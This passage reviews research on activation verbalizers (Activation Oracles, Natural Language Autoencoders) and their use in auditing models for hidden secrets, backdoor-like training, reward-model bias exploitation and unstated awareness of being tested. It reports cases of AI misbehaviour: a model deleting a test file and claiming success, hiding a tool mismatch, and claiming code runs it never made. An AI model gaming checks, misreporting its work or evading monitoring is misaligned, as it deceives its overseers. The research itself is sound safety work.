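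To measure how common this is, Gong and colleagues collected 1,146 nouns and looked up which two colours occur most often with each noun in a large body of web text. They then asked each of four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which of the two colours the thing has. They counted a noun as biased for a model if the model chose the more common colour whichever option came first. The source prompts always gave the less common colour, and the "show rate" is the share of answers that named it. They report that the show rate was 11.84% to 28.47% lower for biased nouns than for the others, depending on the model, and 18.84% lower on average. For biased nouns it was between 23% and 48%, which is worse than choosing at random between the two colours.

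This test differs from PersonaQA because the word "purple" is in the source prompt, so a verbalizer that perfectly reconstructed the input text would get full marks. If the vector for "broccoli" did encode the colour, a failure means the explanation is wrong even about the input.

Their correction, BALOR, compares two runs of the verbalizer. One is the usual patched run on the inspection prompt T. The other runs on T*, the same question with the ordinary word "broccoli" in place of the patched token, which shows what the model would say without the source prompt. The corrected score for each possible next token y is

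(1 + α) · s(y | T) − α · s(y | T*)

where s is the verbalizer's raw score for the token and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that "green" leads "purple" by 2 points in the ordinary run and by only 0.5 in the patched run. The patch has moved the model towards purple, but not far enough to change the answer. With α = 1, the lead becomes 2 × 0.5 − 2 = −1, and the model now answers "purple".

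On biased colour questions, BALOR raised the show rate from 23% to 56% for Llama 3 8B and from 48% to 73% for Qwen3 4B. It also beat plain Patchscopes in nearly all tests on gender, culture and age, where the source prompt contradicts a stereotype. The gains suggest that the vectors often contained the unusual attribute. But the unusual attribute was the right answer in every test item, so a correction that only pushed the model away from its usual answer would also have scored well. A fairer test would include items where the usual answer is right, such as green broccoli.

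The wording of the inspection prompt also affects the explanation. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a passage mentions the New Zealand fifty-cent coin. LatentQA's verbalizer gave the New Zealand dollar when prompted for the "monetary unit" and the fifty-cent coin when prompted for the "legal tender". When the question included the claim that the currency must be the shekel, the verbalizer's output agreed with it.

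### What Activation Oracles recovered

Karvonen and colleagues responded to the challenge in an earlier version of Li's paper by testing their Activation Oracles on PersonaQA. The original data were not public, so they built their own version with 100 people. They used only the shuffled variant, in which guessing from the name doesn't help but every answer is a word the verbalizer already knows. The oracle had been trained only on vectors from the original model, not from a fine-tuned one. In the test, it received the vectors for "My name is" followed by the person's name, along with a question such as "What is this person's favorite food?"

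An untrained verbalizer was right about 5% of the time. Trained oracles averaged about 14% on three open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. Each oracle gave one answer per question, while Patchscopes gave 32, so this is decent evidence that a verbalizer can retrieve facts that are in neither the input text nor its own training.

This evidence is not conclusive, because training may also have taught the oracle to answer briefly and favour common answers, which would raise its score even if it read nothing from the vectors. Running the same oracle on vectors from the model before fine-tuning would show how much of the 14% is guessing. A yes-or-no version with equal numbers of true and false statements partly controls for guessing, and the trained oracles clearly beat the untrained verbalizer there as well. For Llama and Qwen, they even beat the fine-tuned models themselves, which would be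 unlikely if the oracles only reconstructed the name. The fine-tuned models answered open questions about these people with over 80% accuracy, but yes-or-no questions with only about 55%.

The low scores also have more than one possible explanation. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the fine-tuned models' knowledge was brittle and that Li's probes reached only 25% on a related dataset, so nobody knows what a perfect verbalizer would score. Still, at 14%, about six of every seven answers are wrong, and the oracle gives no sign of doubt because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty. The test also doesn't show whether a verbalizer could report something it has no word for.

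### What reconstruction adds

Natural Language Autoencoders describe a vector without being asked a question about it, and a second model must be able to rebuild the vector from the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that this makes the descriptions better evidence than answers to direct questions, because a question can itself suggest a plausible answer. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, for example, the verbalizer can guess a reply from the question alone. When they trained their own question-answering verbalizers, they found confident fabrications, and rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10%.

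A description could help the second model rebuild the vector by copying out the input, which is called text inversion. Descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer, so they can't hold the whole input, but they sometimes quote sentences from it. The researchers also tested whether the descriptions carried information in a private code by paraphrasing them, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points. None of these changes reduced the quality of reconstruction much, so most of the useful information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

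The descriptions still contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's vectors and compare them with the input text. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, a description correctly mentioned records of the Joseon dynasty but also named a chronicle that did not appear in the text. Most false claims were related to the text.

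With more training, reconstruction improved but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. One plausible reason is that naming the wrong chronicle from the right dynasty still brings the rebuilt vector closer to the original. Consistent with this, when the researchers deleted single claims from a description, losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one, and losing a false but related claim hurt more than losing an unrelated one. These differences hold on average but are too noisy to identify which claim is false. Repetition is a more practical guide, since claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The researchers advise reading for recurring themes and distrusting details.

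Reconstruction also doesn't distinguish the inspected model's knowledge from the verbalizer's. If the verbalizer adds Diana's dates from memory, the reconstructor, which began as a copy of the same model, can probably rebuild the vector equally well with or without them.

The analysis of false claims also covers only statements about the input text, because only those can be checked directly. Researchers are mostly interested in other claims, such as whether the model suspects it is being tested. The error rate for those claims could be higher or lower, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have to support them indirectly, by changing the situation or the description and checking whether the results change as expected.

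## Can self-explanation help to check that a model is safe?

Developers judge a model's safety mostly from what it writes and does in tests. Such tests can miss knowledge or aims that the model never states, and they can mislead if the model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. If the hidden representations contain this information, a verbalizer might put it into words, even when nobody knew to look for it. Even an unreliable verbalizer could be useful, as long as investigators can easily check its leads and these reveal things that simpler methods miss.

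### Secrets planted on purpose

Nobody knows which aims real models conceal, so researchers use auditing games, in which they train a model to hide something and then try to uncover it. Karvonen and colleagues tested their Activation Oracles on three kinds of secret-keeping model from an earlier study. In the Taboo game, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B each give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never say it. Other Gemma models answer as if the user were a particular gender but deny knowing the user's gender. A version of Llama 3.3 70B receives instructions in base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, and follows them without revealing them.

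The researchers gave these models prompts that ask for the secret, and the models answered without revealing it. They then gave the oracle the vectors for the whole prompt and one direct question. The oracle found the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, which was based on the logit lens. On the hidden instructions, the scores were 59% and 52%. The Taboo result is more convincing because the word is nowhere in the prompt and wasn't used as a secret in the oracle's training data. The hidden instructions are in the prompt in encoded form, so an oracle that reconstructed the prompt could in principle decode them.

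The oracle compares less favourably with simple prompting. The best method without access to the activations was to have the model write the user's side of the conversation, starting from words like "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three tasks and did worse on the third.

In a fourth test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned six models to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. Half of the training data was ordinary chat, which kept most of the models well behaved on other topics. An auditing agent, itself a language model, had to work out what the fine-tuning had changed, using either the output of the Activation Difference Lens or the oracle's description of the same difference vectors.

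Both methods averaged 2 out of 5, slightly above the prompting methods. A 2 means that the agent identified the topic of the fine-tuning but didn't notice that anything was wrong with the model. Only one of the six models misbehaved outside its topic, so a higher score may not have been possible for the others. The lens relies partly on a Patchscope, so the tie also means that an untrained method matched the oracle. Unlike the oracle, though, the lens had to be tuned for the task.

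All these models differ from the originals in one or two deliberate ways. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training changes a model in many more ways at once, and that their results come from controlled settings.

### Auditing a model before release

Anthropic has used Natural Language Autoencoders on models it was about to release. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who mentioned vodka. The descriptions of its vectors referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply and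 hardly ever any other foreign language.

This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" native language from faint cues. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language, and they later found such examples. This discovery is probably the best evidence that the method is useful in practice, because the faulty data exist whether or not the descriptions were faithful, and it's hard to think of a question that would have led an investigator to them.

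In another case, the researchers rigged a code tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. To check that the model had relied on its own earlier answer, the researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. The graph too showed an early answer ending in 91 outweighing the tool's result.

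#### Unstated awareness of being tested

If a model represents its situation as a test, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. To measure how often Opus 4.6 represents its situation this way, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of its responses, generated a description for each token, and counted the transcript as "aware" if any description referred to an evaluation. A language model graded the descriptions, and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 they had graded by hand.

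Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the rate as 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% on ordinary conversations from Claude's website.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could test these figures only indirectly. The rate rose across six evaluations when they added a vector associated with being tested to the model's activations, and fell when they subtracted it. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations they tried, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

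The measure also failed on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, where the descriptions indicated awareness less often than the model's own writing did. Random sampling can easily miss a short passage in a long response, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to a written suspicion didn't mention it. The researchers therefore recommend using the rate only to compare conditions. It can't measure how strongly or how often a model suspects a test.

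#### The auditing game

They also ran an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the auditor. To win, it had to establish that the model had learned of these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd behaviours.

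According to Anthropic, the auditor won 12% to 15% of the time when it had an autoencoder but no access to the training data. Without the autoencoder it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor first noticed the chocolate and then found descriptions of it as a known reward-model bias. Searching the training data worked better when the auditor could search only the pretraining text, where it found the Oxford documents almost at once. The autoencoder added nothing in that setting, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it almost a distraction.

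Two details of the set-up favoured the autoencoder. The researchers extended an existing grading rule, which gave credit mainly for evidence from training data, to include evidence from inside the model. They also knew from earlier work which layer to read. An autoencoder trained on a later layer produced references to specific biases but not to reward models.

The verbalizer also began as a copy of the suspect model, so its information about the Oxford study may have come from its own weights instead of the vectors. This hardly matters in this game, because the auditor learns either way that the suspect was trained on the study. But the source would matter a great deal if the auditor wanted to establish what the suspect was representing at a particular moment, such as whether it represented its situation as a test.

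### Use in later system cards

Anthropic continued to use the method in 2026 and reported the results in system cards, the documents it publishes about the testing of each new model. In the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls the method an "activation verbalizer". It had earlier used the name "activation oracle" but changed it to avoid confusion with the method of Karvonen and colleagues.

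In simulated test conversations, 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns showed awareness of being evaluated, usually without the model writing about it, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In real coding sessions inside Anthropic, the rate of awareness was about 0.3%. But a second measure, a probe built from prompts that do or don't mention a test, agreed only weakly with the descriptions. Anthropic places more confidence in the transcripts that both methods flagged, and nobody knows which method is right where they disagree.

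Anthropic also reports in the card that, in an earlier version of the model, suppressing the vectors associated with being tested moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with users' harmful requests. A model that recognises tests may therefore look somewhat safer in them than it is.

In one training episode, Mythos Preview had to make failing tests pass without modifying any test files. It deleted a test file and reported success without mentioning this. A verbalizer's descriptions of about 10% of its tokens referred to a grader, although the model never wrote about one. A sparse autoencoder found no feature for grading, but Anthropic suspects it was too small to have learned one. Anthropic is inclined to trust the descriptions because they recur so often. However, this repetition is weaker evidence than it seems, because the system prompt stated what would earn a reward,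 and a verbalizer that only reconstructed the context could also produce many references to grading.

By September, Anthropic had automated much of this work. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an investigator, also a Claude model, that reads a transcript and uses a Natural Language Autoencoder to look for differences between what the model under investigation wrote and what it represented internally. Anthropic had already used this procedure for Claude Opus 5. For Mythos 5.1, it applied the procedure to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model, so the method helped to interpret suspicious behaviour more than to detect it.

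In one of these transcripts, a coding session, the model had no means of running code but reported that "in my runs" one strategy won decisively. The descriptions at those tokens included "never actually ran it in the session". A careful reader of the transcript would already know that the claim was false. The descriptions also suggest that the model represented it as false, which would make it a fabrication rather than a mistake. But a verbalizer might infer from the context that the claim was false, just as the reader would. Anthropic found several patterns of this kind, including awareness of wrongdoing, and judged that none indicated significant misalignment.

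The computation required limits how widely anyone can use the method. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each vector, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. For large-scale monitoring of Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features instead.

### Vague answers and a bias towards "No"

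In March 2026, a team in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tried the published Activation Oracles for Qwen 3 on tasks the oracles had not been trained on. The results were mostly disappointing. Claude Opus, acting as judge, classified 49.4% of 77 answers about the model's reasoning as vague or generic. Such answers are hard to disprove and give an investigator little to follow up.

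The team's most direct experiment tested whether the oracle reads more than the nearby words. They gave Qwen 3 either a complete problem, such as one with a swimming pool's length and width, or a version with some of the information missing. They then picked 54 neutral phrases from its reasoning, such as "No, because it's a", that could occur in either case. If the oracle read more than the nearby words, it should give different answers for the same phrase in the two versions. The oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases and never correctly identified what was missing. When nothing was missing, it reported missing information 59% of the time.

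This is strong evidence against relying on the oracle for such questions, but weaker evidence that it failed to use information in the vectors. Qwen 3 may not have detected that anything was missing, in which case the vectors held no such information for the oracle to read. A probe trained on the same vectors could have helped to show whether the information was there.

The team also asked the oracle why Qwen 3 was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after the team removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. More encouragingly, when the team steered Qwen 3 very slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected a change that a language model could not yet see in the output.

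Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) responded to these criticisms in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They accept that vagueness and hallucination are real problems, but argue that some of the near-chance scores came from how the answers were scored. Neel Nanda supervised both this project and the one that criticised the oracles, and Adam Karvonen, who led the original work on the oracles, mentored the team behind the response.

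One example is sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to suit the user. The original oracle tended to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions, which gives an accuracy of 0.50 on a balanced test, the same as guessing. But the oracle also assigns a score to each possible answer, and the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" can still be informative. If the difference is −1 for a sycophantic response and −3 for an honest one, the oracle answers "No" both times but still correctly ranks the sycophantic response higher.

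The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures this ranking:

AUC = P(s₊ > s₋)

Here s₊ is the score difference for a randomly chosen sycophantic response, and s₋ is the score difference for a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The original oracle's AUC was 0.83, so its scores contained a good deal of information about sycophancy that its answers did not show.

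This only partly answers the criticism. Someone who asks the oracle a question will read the "No", and choosing a better cut-off requires labelled examples, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. The earlier team also reported an AUC of 0.60 on just 20 prompts. The bias can explain that figure only if they calculated it from the yes-or-no answers rather than the underlying scores.

#### A better oracle

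Bauer and colleagues also changed the training. They blame much of the vagueness on the LatentQA data, whose questions often ask for prompt details that the vectors may not contain. In their replacement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a piece of the inspected model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its vectors. They also trained the oracle on text that the inspected model had written, gave it vectors from five neighbouring layers, and inserted the vectors at twice the strength.

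To measure the effect, they built AObench, a set of eleven tests that includes several of the earlier team's tasks. In one test, the oracle receives identical tokens from different contexts, similar to the swimming pool experiment. The overall score, where 0 is chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and the new questions alone raised it to 0.310. A combined score for avoiding hallucination rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. They call the gains in capability "marginal" and the gains in ease of use substantial.

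Asking the oracle the same question repeatedly also helps. On the Taboo game, 46.6% of its answers were right when it received a single vector. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per item and kept only the items on which at least eight agreed. The agreed answer was right for 94.3% of these items, but they made up only 19.4% of the total. This may still suit an auditor, because a few reliable leads are more useful than many doubtful ones.

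But agreement can't expose an error that the oracle makes consistently. When the earlier team asked the oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it kept returning 10 and 12, whatever the problem. Bauer and colleagues write that oracles "still hallucinate frequently" even with the new training.

### Is a black-box reader worth having?

Most interpretability research tries to identify the parts of a computation and how they work together. Karvonen and colleagues give this up to get direct answers, and call the result "black-box interpretability". Bauer and colleagues defend this trade-off and don't think the failures of current oracles are a reason to abandon the approach. They expect that training models to explain activations may work better as models become more capable, and place the oracles within what Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of LatentQA, called "scalable end-to-end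 interpretability" in December 2025.

The drawback is that the explainer needs checking too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of a vector led to a description. A probe or a sparse autoencoder applies a much simpler operation, which leaves less room for invention. They therefore use the descriptions to generate hypotheses and then test these by other means. This worked well for the faulty training data. Testing is harder for claims about what a model suspects, and harder still when the investigator, the verbalizer and the grader are all versions of Claude, which may share blind spots.

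Simpler methods may also be enough. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracle could identify hallucinations, but that plain prompting also did this well. The oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained for specific tasks matched probes but never clearly beat them. Early in the project, the team also trained a model that received the full preceding text instead of the vectors, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They don't consider this single run strong evidence. If the result held up, an oracle could still show what a particular vector contains, but it would be no better at monitoring a model than another model that reads the text.

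They add that in many settings an investigator can learn the same thing by reading the model's written reasoning. This depends on the reasoning being an honest record. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among its best models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Bauer and colleagues expect oracles to be most valuable for models that do much of their reasoning in activations without writing it down.

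One could also ask the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the model could then put together clues it had not connected at the time, and that a deceptive model could lie. A verbalizer receives only one vector, which limits how much it can work out afterwards, and its training rewards a full description of that vector. They offer this as a conjecture, and their experiments don't compare the two approaches. They add that some information may be impossible to put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger even when mechanistic methods can detect it.
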